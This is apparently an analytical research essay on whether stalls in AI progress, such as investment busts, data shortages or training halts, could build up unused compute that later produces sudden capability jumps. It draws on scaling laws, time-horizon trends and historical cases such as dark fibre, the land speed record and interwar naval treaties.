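In practice, nobody could pool everything. Renters already pay extra for the fast connections that large runs need. 财联社 reported that in November SpaceX cut the rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk said that prices for large clusters, the kind used for training, were still rising. There can therefore be a glut of scattered chips and a shortage of the connected clusters that a frontier run needs at the same time.

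Moving the chips to one place would hardly be easier. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 10 million chips need 14 gigawatts, as much as 14 gigawatt-scale data centres. The buyer would have to leave most of them in place and link the sites, which slows training when chips have to exchange results often. Mixing old and new chips also slows training, because in standard training fast chips wait for slow ones unless engineers give the fast chips more of the work. If these problems made half the chips unusable, the run after a three-year bust would be only 3.6 times the size of the old record, equal to about 11 months of growth.

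It would also cost about $79 billion at September's rent for an H100, since ten million chips running for 100 days use 24 billion chip-hours. If rents fell almost to running costs, the total would be about $8 billion, but a buyer trying to rent every chip in the world would soon push rents back up.

### Who could buy the chips?

Surviving technology companies are the most likely buyers of the compute. Transformer suggests that those with enough cash and conviction could buy it for "cents on the dollar" and might speed up their research. But it expects a crash to delay AI progress overall, since most investors would want ordinary returns and might leave the field. A company such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds the deciding vote, could ignore pressure from investors for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic, which rely on outside money.

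Governments don't need to make a profit, and they have run large clusters before. The US government's Summit supercomputer had more than 27,000 V100 chips. A government that feared a rival could buy several bankrupt data centres at once or order their owners to cooperate. But it would be spending during a financial crisis, and the Bank of England warns that rising public debt already limits how well governments can respond to shocks. Buying a few large sites would be much easier than buying them all.

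For new entrants, the fall in prices matters more. With $100 million, a start-up could rent about 13,000 H100s for 100 days at September's price, or about 64,000 if rents fell by 80%. By Barnett's estimate, either number could be enough to train a frontier model, though both are far smaller than the million chips used in the example. After such a fall in rents, many more groups could build models close to today's best without anyone building a better one.

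Instead of training a model, some groups could download an open-weight one, whose developer has published the numbers inside it, and run it on cheap old chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* calculates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Ornn sells data on chip prices, so it has an interest in this market. The economics would favour open-weight models even more after a bust. That could help small businesses and universities, but it would also help criminals because, as the Bank of England points out, safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models.

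So a bust could affect the world suddenly even without a sudden improvement in the most capable models. The number of people able to misuse an existing capability might rise quickly, even if the warning time before new capabilities hardly changed.

### The unused fibre of the telecoms crash

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid enormous amounts of optical fibre because they believed internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied the data at the time, tells Transformer that traffic was only doubling each year. Several companies went bankrupt, and others lost at least 90% of their value. Spending on telecoms equipment grew by 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, then fell by 24% in 2001, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002).

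How much fibre sat idle depends on what counts as idle. Fibre carries nothing until a company "lights" it by adding equipment at each end. Channel Futures (2001) put the unlit share in the United States at 80%. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* reports that some financial analysts claimed it was 95%, which a fibre manufacturer disputed. Yet eWeek reported in September 2001 that the consultancy TeleChoice had found 63% of the routes between major cities to be at or near capacity. These figures can all be roughly right if companies were using most of their lit capacity while many other strands in the same cables were unlit.

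The price of long-distance capacity fell sharply. Light Reading gives the example of a line between Los Angeles and New York that dropped from $1.8 million a year in early 2000 to $200,000. But the cheaper capacity didn't help customers who couldn't connect to it. In Seattle, the last few hundred feet of fibre from the street to a building could cost $200,000, so many buildings stayed unconnected. Idle AI chips would be similarly hard to use without fast links between them.

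TeleChoice thought the dark fibre might be used up as early as 2004. Simple arithmetic gives a similar date, since if 20% of the fibre was lit and traffic doubled every year, demand would have grown fivefold and filled the rest in about 2.3 years. Instead, companies used additional wavelengths of light to send more signals down each lit strand, and much of the dark fibre stayed dark. In April 2006, about five years after the crash, Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* described it as beginning to come into use, with internet phone calls leading the way. The article attributes the change to rising demand and gives no sign of a sudden surge. The evidence is thin, since these are mostly trade reports and forecasts, but it suggests that the leftover fibre made growth cheaper without making it abrupt.

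The comparison with fibre overstates how long AI chips stay useful. The ducts that hold fibre last for decades, and a company can replace the fibre inside them fairly cheaply. New equipment can also make an old strand carry far more traffic. If demand took five years to return, most AI chip designs would be past the age at which labs have used them for frontier training.

Data-centre buildings, power connections and cooling systems are more like the ducts. Goedecke estimates that land, power, cooling and similar items make up 30 to 50% of a data centre's cost. Much of this would still be usable after the chips had aged, so when investors returned, companies could put new chips into old sites instead of waiting for new sites to be built. The recovery would then depend mainly on how fast factories could make chips, and a long bust would probably have closed some production lines and kept new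 ones from being built.

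## What builds up during a shortage of training data?

During a data shortage, companies can still afford new chips, but they no longer have enough fresh text to make full use of them in pretraining. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by about 3%, while the compute developers use for pretraining grows fourfold.

### Why more compute stops helping

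Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The best-known formula for loss, the Chinchilla scaling law, has three terms:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss from the model being too small, and the second is the loss from too little data. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Researchers estimate the other constants from many small training runs and use the formula to forecast the results of a large one.

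Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, and under the law, both should grow at about the same rate. A lab with four times the compute should therefore double both its model's size and its data. If its compute grows fourfold every year, it needs twice as much text every year.

Suppose the first two terms add 0.1 each to the loss, and both exponents are 0.34. After four years the lab has 256 times the compute. If it can make its model and its dataset each 16 times larger, the avoidable loss falls from 0.2 to about 0.08. If it has no new text and puts all the compute into a larger model, the avoidable loss falls only to about 0.115, and no amount of compute will bring it below 0.1.

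The lab can also train on the same text again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this helps by training more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs (complete passes through the data). In one comparison, a model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion unique tokens.

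They fitted a formula in which each repeat is worth a little less than the one before:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. R* is a constant, estimated at about 15. However often a lab repeats its data, D′ can't exceed (1 + R*) times U, or about 16 times U.

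The table applies this to a lab that has trained on all its text once when the shortage begins. Its compute then grows fourfold a year, and each year it doubles both the size of its model and the number of passes over the text.

| Years into the shortage | Compute | Passes through the text | Value, as a multiple of the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 10.5 |
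| 6 | 4,096 | 64 | 15.8 |

For the first two years, the shortage hardly matters. Between the fourth and sixth years, the lab uses 16 times as much compute to get 50% more out of its text.

The later rows are probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes that extra passes never do harm. A model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning that it begins to memorise that text and gets worse at predicting other text. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 fit left out most of the runs in which this happened. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also warns that extra passes can hurt. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) describes a newer law with a penalty for overfitting, which rises with more passes, a larger model or a smaller dataset. A lab with plenty of chips and little text would be tempted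 to make more passes or train a larger model.

Shortages can also affect only one kind of data. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studies mixtures of scarce and plentiful data, and cites evidence that good text in another language can partly make up for a shortage of text in the target language. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding code to English text could double the effective amount of data, even for tasks without code.

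### Getting more from the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how well a lab could train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text and first tuned the standard method, which repeats the data and enlarges the model. The lowest loss they reached this way was 3.75. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted.

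They then increased weight decay, a setting that discourages a model from memorising, to about 30 times its usual strength. With this change, larger models did better every time, and extrapolating the trend gave a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. Next they trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Each model seems to pick up somewhat different patterns, so the average is better than any single model's prediction. With both changes, the estimated limit fell to 3.17.

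The standard method would have needed 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss. No lab can train infinitely many infinitely large models, but a group of five models that the researchers did train matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. The researchers also had eight models generate text together, then trained one model an eighth of their combined size on a mixture of that text and the original. The smaller model kept 83% of the improvement.

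A 5.17-fold gain would postpone the shortage by about 2.4 years for a lab whose need for text doubles each year. The researchers expect the gain to persist in larger training runs, but they tested it only up to 1.6 billion tokens, far fewer than the roughly 11 trillion that a model with 530 billion parameters needs under the Chinchilla law.

The gain was larger when the researchers gave an existing model with 3 billion parameters extra training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. The average of eight such models scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained in the usual way on the full set of 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%.

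Methods like these use a lot of compute to reduce the amount of data needed, which is worthwhile when chips are plentiful and text is scarce. Labs can adopt each method as soon as it works, and much of the progress would therefore happen during the shortage.

### Where the spare compute goes

Muennighoff and colleagues quoted an estimate that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Whether or not that estimate was right, AI progress sped up that year, probably in large part because labs changed how they used their compute.

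The most important new use of compute was reinforcement learning. A model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires problems and a way to check the answers, but little new human writing. The model's own attempts supply most of the training material, so more compute produces more of it.

Labs can also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Earlier studies found that this can make models worse. However, Kim and colleagues had a small model write text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mix of that text and the original text. The new model did better than the first. The improvement required more compute but no new human text.

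A lab may need fewer human examples even where they still matter. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training repeatedly on the same worked examples of long reasoning can be better than adding new ones.

Other chips can let a trained model reason for longer before it answers, or serve more customers. Serving customers brings in money for more chips, so a shortage of text needn't reduce investment.

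All this makes a later jump smaller. Suppose compute grows 64-fold during a three-year shortage. If labs had no use for the new chips, a discovery that ended the shortage would let them increase pretraining 64-fold at once. But if reinforcement learning had meanwhile brought as much progress as an eightfold increase in pretraining, the discovery would add only the progress from the remaining eightfold increase, assuming that the two methods improve much the same abilities. More of the original jump would remain if they improve different ones.

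The chips are in use during a data shortage, but labs can still redirect them, as they could after a training halt. The stock of chips keeps growing as long as the less efficient uses bring in enough money to pay for it.

### Did reinforcement learning release an overhang?

AI time horizons have grown faster since 2024, possibly because developers found a new use for spare compute. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that time horizons doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023.

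Progress also sped up on other measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several trend lines on four measures of capability. On three of them, the best fit had separate lines for ordinary models and reasoning models. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought and are trained with heavy use of reinforcement learning. They began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The fourth measure, which tested models on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

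One explanation is that the compute used for reinforcement learning was catching up with the compute used for pretraining. Suppose reinforcement learning starts with 1% of a lab's training compute and reaches 50% two years later, while the total grows fourfold a year. Its compute then grows 16 × 50 = 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. Once it has half the total, it can't grow much faster than the total. The lab keeps its gains, but progress returns to roughly its old speed.

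*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It calculates that two years of the faster growth would make time horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend, equivalent to about two extra years of progress. In 2025, another commenter guessed that the gain would be less than one year.

The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. This is strong evidence against the idea that the gain had ended by the start of the year. It doesn't rule out a slowdown in 2027, and a trend line fitted to many months of data would be slow to show one. A commenter on the early-2026 post argued that a slowdown was already visible in the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

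AI's own contribution to research might also be a new cause of the faster growth. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that this contribution has made progress there about 1.7 times as fast. If so, it may have become the main source of acceleration just as the gain from reinforcement learning was fading. The time-horizon data alone couldn't distinguish this sequence from a single long acceleration.

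*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, gives a different reading. In a November 2026 comment, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so Anthropic's acceleration might be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. In that case, the frontier kept improving quickly because Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI, and the gain could still run out.

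The published evidence isn't enough to settle this. METR had access to internal data that nostalgebraist lacks, but acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Davidson also thinks some of the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, although that share could be small if AI labour explains most of the acceleration.

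Measurement problems also make the size of the acceleration uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through part of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024, which may have exaggerated the first acceleration, but not the later growth to as much as 27 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task changed the doubling times by less than 10%.

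It is less clear how far the gains extend beyond tasks with checkable answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares task-length estimates based on METR's tasks with what OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. If so, a method that could teach such judgement would still have a large effect, because the compute moved to reinforcement learning has improved that judgement less.

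The first large increases in reinforcement learning didn't bring a sudden leap. ryan_greenblatt had thought that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 if labs greatly increased reinforcement learning. Instead, progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps. Labs had to build tasks and reliable ways to grade them, and they did so at different times. This is only one case, and labs hadn't been saving up unused chips for years before it.

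### A method that needs less data

A data shortage would end most suddenly if someone found a method that learns much more from each example. Human learning shows that this is possible. Someone who took in 40,000 tokens of language a day would encounter about 440 million in 30 years, and a training set of 11 trillion tokens is about 25,000 times as large. The comparison is rough, since people also learn from their senses and from acting in the world, and evolution has prepared their brains for learning. It also doesn't show that anyone will soon build such efficient learning into a computer.

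Researchers have already found smaller improvements. Most language models predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model learns to restore text in which tokens have been removed or altered, and because the affected tokens differ on each pass, one passage provides many different training examples. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) finds that this approach does better when text is limited and a lab has enough compute for many passes over the data.

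A larger improvement would make the accumulated chips much more useful. Suppose a new method makes each token ten times as useful but needs ten times as much processing per token. By the Chinchilla rule, the lab should also make its model ten times larger, so the training run needs 100 times the compute. If the lab found the method on the first day of the shortage, it would need about 3.3 years of fourfold annual growth in compute to use it fully. After four years of shortage, it would already have 256 times its original compute and could start the full run immediately.

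Even if the lab worked up to that size in smaller steps, it might need only several months instead of 3.3 years. If the method were only twice as efficient, the lab could use four times the compute at first, and most of its extra chips would stay in their current uses. The size of the jump depends on whichever is smaller, the new demand for compute or the stock available to meet it.

A model that kept learning during use could also end the shortage. Today, a model that works through a difficult project usually has to rely on notes the next time, because the work doesn't change its parameters. If it could learn lasting skills from each job, the chips serving customers would produce training data without being reassigned, and a company running a million copies of the model might combine what they had all learned.

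### Chips that language models pay for

Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI forecasts, makes a related argument but uses Davidson's fire and dry wood to stand for different things. Davidson worries that language models will soon start an intelligence explosion. Nesov doesn't see one coming, because he thinks today's models learn deep skills too slowly. For example, a model can't learn to play chess well from notes. It needs reinforcement learning, and in practice its developers often build the new skill into the next model.

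Nesov thinks this delay cancels most of the advantage of thinking quickly. Suppose half of a research project consists of learning new skills, and AIs do that half no faster than people. Even if they do the other half 100 times faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast.

Nesov worries about the hardware that builds up. Revenue and investment from language models pay for enormous numbers of chips and the factories that make them. If someone finds a different method that learns deep skills quickly, it will have all this hardware to run on, which it wouldn't have had ten years ago. Human researchers might find that method about as soon as AIs would.

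One reader objected that language models can already understand technical work and generate ideas, which may be enough to design their own successor. AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration, which supports the objection, although Nesov's argument allows for a twofold speed-up. However, models failed to design useful evaluations in METR's November tests, so they may still be poor at the open-ended work needed to find a new method.

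Gradual progress could also fill the gap, without depending on a single discovery. Nesov accepts that reinforcement learning can train a model to match the best people at almost any narrow skill, given suitable tasks, and expects AI to take over preparing those tasks. Models would then acquire one skill after another, leaving less for a new method to add. Models might also gradually become able to learn during use. At 40,000 tokens a day, three years of a person's reading and thinking comes to about 44 million tokens, only 44 times what some models could take in at once in 2025. If chips with more memory make such long inputs practical, a model could draw on years of its own experience, although nobody yet knows whether this would give it deep skills.

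A new method might also need years of refinement. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer was introduced, but part of that time went into building larger clusters. Those clusters would already exist by the time a new method arrived, so it could spread faster. Most machine learning methods rely on the same kinds of calculation, though a new one might still run poorly on chips that companies had chosen for language models.

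These objections affect the chance and size of a jump more than they affect Nesov's basic point. Even if language models can do everything he doubts they can, the chips bought for them would still be available to any method that made better use of the hardware.

### When would the shortage end?

Nobody can set the date of a discovery by law or budget, or reliably estimate how long it will take to find an unknown method. By contrast, a government can choose the day a training halt ends, and a company that wants more compute after a freeze can estimate how long a data centre will take to build.

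Daniel Kokotajlo once guessed that the chance of a breakthrough leading to superhuman programmers within a year or two was about 8% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one within five years would be 34%. If three years passed without one, the chance for the next year would still be 8%, but labs that had quadrupled their compute each year would have 64 times as much compute as at the start to use with the breakthrough.

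The chance of discovering a method that needs less text probably wouldn't stay constant. A shortage gives every lab a reason to look for one, and AI researchers could speed up the search. More effort could bring the discovery forward, before the stock of chips grew so large. It could also produce a series of modest improvements that gradually use up the spare compute.

The discovery could come from a group that doesn't own many chips. Kim and colleagues did their experiments at Stanford University, using models far smaller than those at the frontier, and published their code. If a university group found a much better method and published its code too, every lab with a large stock of chips could start testing it that week.

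## Have other technologies jumped after a stall?

The estimates so far come from models or from a few years of AI's own history. Other technologies have also stalled, for example because of a war or a law, while the things they depended on kept improving. If they usually jumped afterwards, an overhang in AI would seem more likely.

### A search through several hundred graphs

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023) reports a search of two collections for such cases and sums up the result as "No". The first collection, AI Impacts' own study of discontinuous progress, has 21 case studies that mostly follow records, such as the longest bridge. The second, the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, has 135 entries that mostly give a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time.

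A case counted only if it showed a clear trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back towards the trend. The pause had to have a cause outside the technology, and the later growth had to come from better inputs.

AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its case studies should have favoured sudden progress. It found a jump of at least ten years' progress in more than half of the 38 trends, but jumps followed accelerating growth more often than they followed a pause.

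The graph that looked most like an overhang shows the performance of optical fibre, measured as data rate multiplied by distance. Performance rose steadily, levelled off and then climbed quickly back to its old trend. Most new generations of fibre needed one big design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came later and brought a larger gain. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed when physicists had got most of what they could from one design and hadn't yet found the next. AI Impacts set both cases aside because it was studying pauses imposed from outside. They are still relevant to a data shortage, which also ends when someone finds a new method.

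The search also covered bans that governments or scientists later lifted. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which suggests alcohol didn't suddenly become much cheaper. This is weak evidence because drinking habits may also have changed, and AI Impacts couldn't find comparable data on costs. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. A conference at Asilomar the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines, some of which still apply.

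American nuclear reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of looser rules hope only for a tenfold fall in costs, back to the level of the 1960s. Nobody predicts a return to the old trend, which AI Impacts calculates would make reactors a million times cheaper. That trend rests on just four years of data, and AI Impacts doubts that it would have lasted. One reader replied that engineers have designed several better generations of reactor that hardly anyone has built. Those designs are an unused stock, but much of the workforce and manufacturing capacity needed to build them never developed.

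AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Temporary bans tend to last, because the coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, and the banned industry has less money to fight it. A ban also drives away investors, who may come back quickly, and skilled people, who take longer. If the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for an input, that input will improve more slowly too.

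The evidence on how long bans last is mixed. AI Impacts cites a study of close votes in American state referendums, which found that only about 40% of policies were still in force after a few decades. Even so, a company waiting for a ban to end before using its spare chips might have to wait a long time.

### The land speed record

The search found one case, the land speed record, in which faster growth followed a pause with an outside cause. In August 1939 the British driver John Cobb reached about 369 mph (594 km/h). The Second World War then turned industry to other work. Cobb raised the record to 394 mph in 1947, but nobody beat that until 1963.

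Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft. According to AI Impacts, private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. In August 1963, the driver Craig Breedlove reached 407 mph in a car powered by a fighter plane's jet engine.

Breedlove's first record was only 13 mph faster than Cobb's, but a burst of records followed. In 25 days of October 1964, three drivers set five records and raised the top speed from 413 to 537 mph. The record rose by about 13.6 mph a year between 1922 and 1939, so the gain in those 25 days equalled about nine years of progress at the pre-war rate. By November 1965 the record was 601 mph. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* puts the rate of progress at 1.8 mph a year before the burst and 164 mph a year during it.

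Even so, the record only partly caught up with its pre-war trend, which would have taken it to about 695 mph by Breedlove's first jet run and 726 mph by late 1965. Between those dates, jet cars cut the shortfall by a little over half, from about 288 mph to 125 mph. Progress then slowed again, and the record rose by only 33 mph in the next 18 years.

Much of the delay probably came from the time it took jet engines to reach people who wanted to put them in cars. The war can't explain the whole pause, because it ended 18 years before the first jet record. The rules of the sport also discouraged jet cars. From 1924 the motor-racing authorities accepted only cars whose engines drove the wheels, and they didn't recognise jet cars for the absolute record until December 1964. But the burst began two months before that, so the rule can't have been the main obstacle. After a training halt, AI labs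 wouldn't have to wait for hardware to reach them, because they would already have the chips.

AI Impacts adds that few people put much money into the record, and that if the record had mattered more, someone might have built a jet car earlier, which would have made progress smoother. This is plausible for a pause that anyone was free to end. But if a law had forbidden jet cars until 1964, greater rewards for breaking the record would probably have made the burst of progress faster, since more teams would have been ready to start.

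### American warships between the world wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the leading naval powers agreed to limit their fleets, may be a second case. The treaty took effect in August 1923 and ended in December 1936, after Japan renounced it. A few years later, the United States was building warships very quickly.

The researcher behind the search checked total tonnage figures for many navies, but a writer on naval history later persuaded the researcher that the figures were unreliable, with some apparently wrong by a factor of ten. The figures appeared to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. If that pattern were real, it would count against the idea that better inputs caused the growth, because all these countries had access to better engines and aircraft.

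Even accurate tonnage figures don't show how well a fleet would fight. Crisher and Souva give this warning in *Power at Sea*, which describes a naval dataset covering the same years, 1865 to 2011. Aircraft improved greatly between the wars, for example, which made aircraft carriers more dangerous without making them heavier. *Power at sea 2.0* (2026) extends the dataset to 2025 and adds 20 variables, so researchers could now repeat the comparison in more detail.

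Counts of American ships are enough to test part of the argument. The counts in the table come from the Naval Historical Center's *U.S. Navy Active Ship Force Levels, 1917-*.

| Date | Surface warships | Fleet aircraft carriers | All active ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1923 | 134 | 0 | 365 |
| July 1931 | 119 | 3 | 308 |
| September 1937 | 153 | 3 | 335 |
| June 1939 | 178 | 5 | 394 |
| December 1941 | 225 | 7 | 790 |
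| December 1942 | 282 | 4 | 1,782 |
| December 1944 | 827 | 25 | 6,084 |

After the treaty ended, the fleet grew by only 18% between September 1937 and June 1939. If the treaty had been holding back unused shipbuilding capacity, rapid growth should have started as soon as it ended. The large expansion came after 1940, when the government was paying for a war.

The treaty probably wasn't the main limit while it was in force. In 1934 Congress authorised the navy to build up to treaty strength but didn't provide the money, so the fleet was presumably still smaller than the treaty allowed. The navy had also grown quickly in the First World War, from 342 active ships in April 1917 to 774 in November 1918, when no treaty had limited it beforehand. The later expansion was larger, so better inputs may have contributed, but most of it came from spending.

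Large ships also took time to build, even with funding. At the end of 1942, the United States had four fleet carriers, three fewer than when it entered the war a year earlier. A year later it had 19. This delay resembles the one at the end of a compute freeze, when labs have funding but must wait for factories and data centres.

The treaty also led American designers to seek more performance from each permitted ton, and Italy to misreport the weight of its ships. A limit on training compute would similarly encourage labs to get more from each permitted run, or to cheat. Either way, some progress would happen during the halt, leaving less to catch up on afterwards.

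### Is compute different from other inputs?

The main objection to the historical evidence, raised in a reader's comment on the AI Impacts blog, is that most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, so better inputs don't help much if that research stops. For AI, the bottleneck may be compute, which will keep getting cheaper even if developers pause frontier work.

If this is right, most of the several hundred graphs are weak evidence about AI. The land speed record is more relevant because it depended heavily on one input, the engine, and the record did partly catch up. AI compute has also grown far faster than engines ever improved. An input that improves by a few per cent a year leaves little to catch up on after a five-year pause.

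The search is also hard to turn into a probability, because AI Impacts doesn't give the number of technologies that an outside event stopped while their inputs kept improving. One catch-up among three such pauses would show almost nothing, but one among fifty would show that overhangs are rare.

The objection also has a weakness, because most of the growth in compute has come from higher spending, which a ban might stop. With better chips alone, a lab could buy only about seven times as much compute for the same money after five years, whereas fivefold annual growth would give it about 3,000 times as much. A ban could also slow improvements in chips. AI Impacts notes that AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for Google's TPUs, which are designed for AI. Record-breaking cars, by contrast, made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so a pause in record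 attempts couldn't slow improvements in the engines.

Overhangs are rare partly for political and human reasons, which also apply to AI, whatever its bottleneck is. Researchers can leave the field, and governments may lift a ban only in part. AI Impacts concludes that progress after a temporary ban would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumed at all. That seems reasonable for a ban that breaks up the labs, but less so if labs keep their staff and continue buying chips. The historical cases are stronger evidence that bans rarely end cleanly than of what a lab could do with a huge stock of chips as soon as a ban ended.

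### Modern chess programs on old computers

Computer chess provides a direct measurement of how much new algorithms can improve performance on old hardware. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 custom chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes an experiment to find the smallest computer that could have played as well with modern software.

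The experimenter ran 10,000 matches on a modern desktop computer, in which the chess program Stockfish 8 played slowed-down versions of itself and a series of older programs. To imitate slower machines, the experimenter limited how many positions Stockfish could examine in each game, then used old benchmarks to match each limit to a processor speed and an approximate year.

The chess program Stockfish reached Kasparov's level, an Elo rating of about 2,850, at 68 million instructions per second. Intel's 486-DX4, a 1994 desktop processor, manages about 70 million. An ordinary computer running Stockfish could therefore have matched the champion three years before a supercomputer did. The newer algorithms had at most the same effect as 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

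The experimenter didn't run Stockfish on a real 486, which would rarely have had the gigabyte of memory the experiment allowed. Old and new processors also differ by about a factor of two in how many positions they examine per instruction. These errors are small compared with a hundredfold gain. Modern software had a smaller advantage on even older machines, since no algorithm can do much with very little compute.

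The result shows how large an overhang could be if better algorithms suddenly became available for existing hardware. It isn't an example of a jump after a stall, because computer chess had neither. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. Programmers found improvements gradually and could use each one immediately. They also tested their ideas on faster computers each year, so they might not have found the same methods if hardware had stopped improving in 1994.

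The experiment also can't show how much room for improvement is left. One commenter noted that it reveals an overhang at the time of Deep Blue, and that later programs may already be close to the best possible. Some problems had little room for improvement from the start. For example, the first sensible method for adding two numbers was already nearly as efficient as any method could be.

The figure is most useful for thinking about algorithms that a rule keeps out of use, such as the banned methods that could build up under Plan A. Chess programmers took about two decades to gain a factor of 100 to 1,000. At the threefold yearly rate used earlier for language models, the same gain could accumulate during a ban of about four to six years.

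### Graphics chips and neural networks in 2012

Image recognition improved abruptly in 2012, when researchers ran a neglected method on hardware that already existed. In ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs labelled photographs, the best program of 2010 got 28.2% wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. In 2011 every team still got at least 25% wrong. In 2012 a program called AlexNet got 16.4% wrong, while every other team again got at least 25% wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*.

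AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, a design for recognising images that researchers had used since at least 1998. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built it and trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Graphics chips perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which neural networks also require. Second Thoughts notes that games were still the chips' main use ten years later. The team also needed ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that had existed only since 2009.

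The size of the jump depends on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. AI Impacts estimates it at three years of progress if the error rate was falling in a straight line, four if the trend was straight on a logarithmic scale, and six if it was straight for 1 divided by the error rate. All three estimates fall below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and two earlier contests are too few to establish a trend. But even a two-year jump is large in AI, so 2012 was probably a real break from the trend.

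Progress then sped up. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* shows object detection accuracy starting to rise in 2012 or 2013 after years of little change, followed by speech and image recognition. Only one or two competition entries used deep learning (neural networks with many layers) in 2012, but almost everyone used it the next year. The method could spread that quickly because graphics cards were cheap and already on sale.

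AlexNet was trained on two of the many millions of graphics cards in existence, so the available hardware would have allowed far larger training runs. Its result was sudden, but most of the gain from that hardware came gradually, because researchers spent years learning to train bigger networks on more chips. Labs later took time to build up reinforcement learning too.

This was an overhang only in the broad sense, because the chips hadn't accumulated during a stall in AI. Gamers had paid for them, and AI researchers had little use for them until they had suitable software, data and methods.

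### The closest stall for each case

None of these cases is a close match for a stall in AI, and the differences matter as much as the similarities.

| Case | Closest stall | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | Training halt | Drivers had to wait for engines, while labs would already have chips |
| Prohibition, recombinant DNA and nuclear power | Training halt | No input grew nearly as fast as AI compute |
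| American navy between the wars | Investment bust, combined with a treaty | A war brought the money back suddenly |
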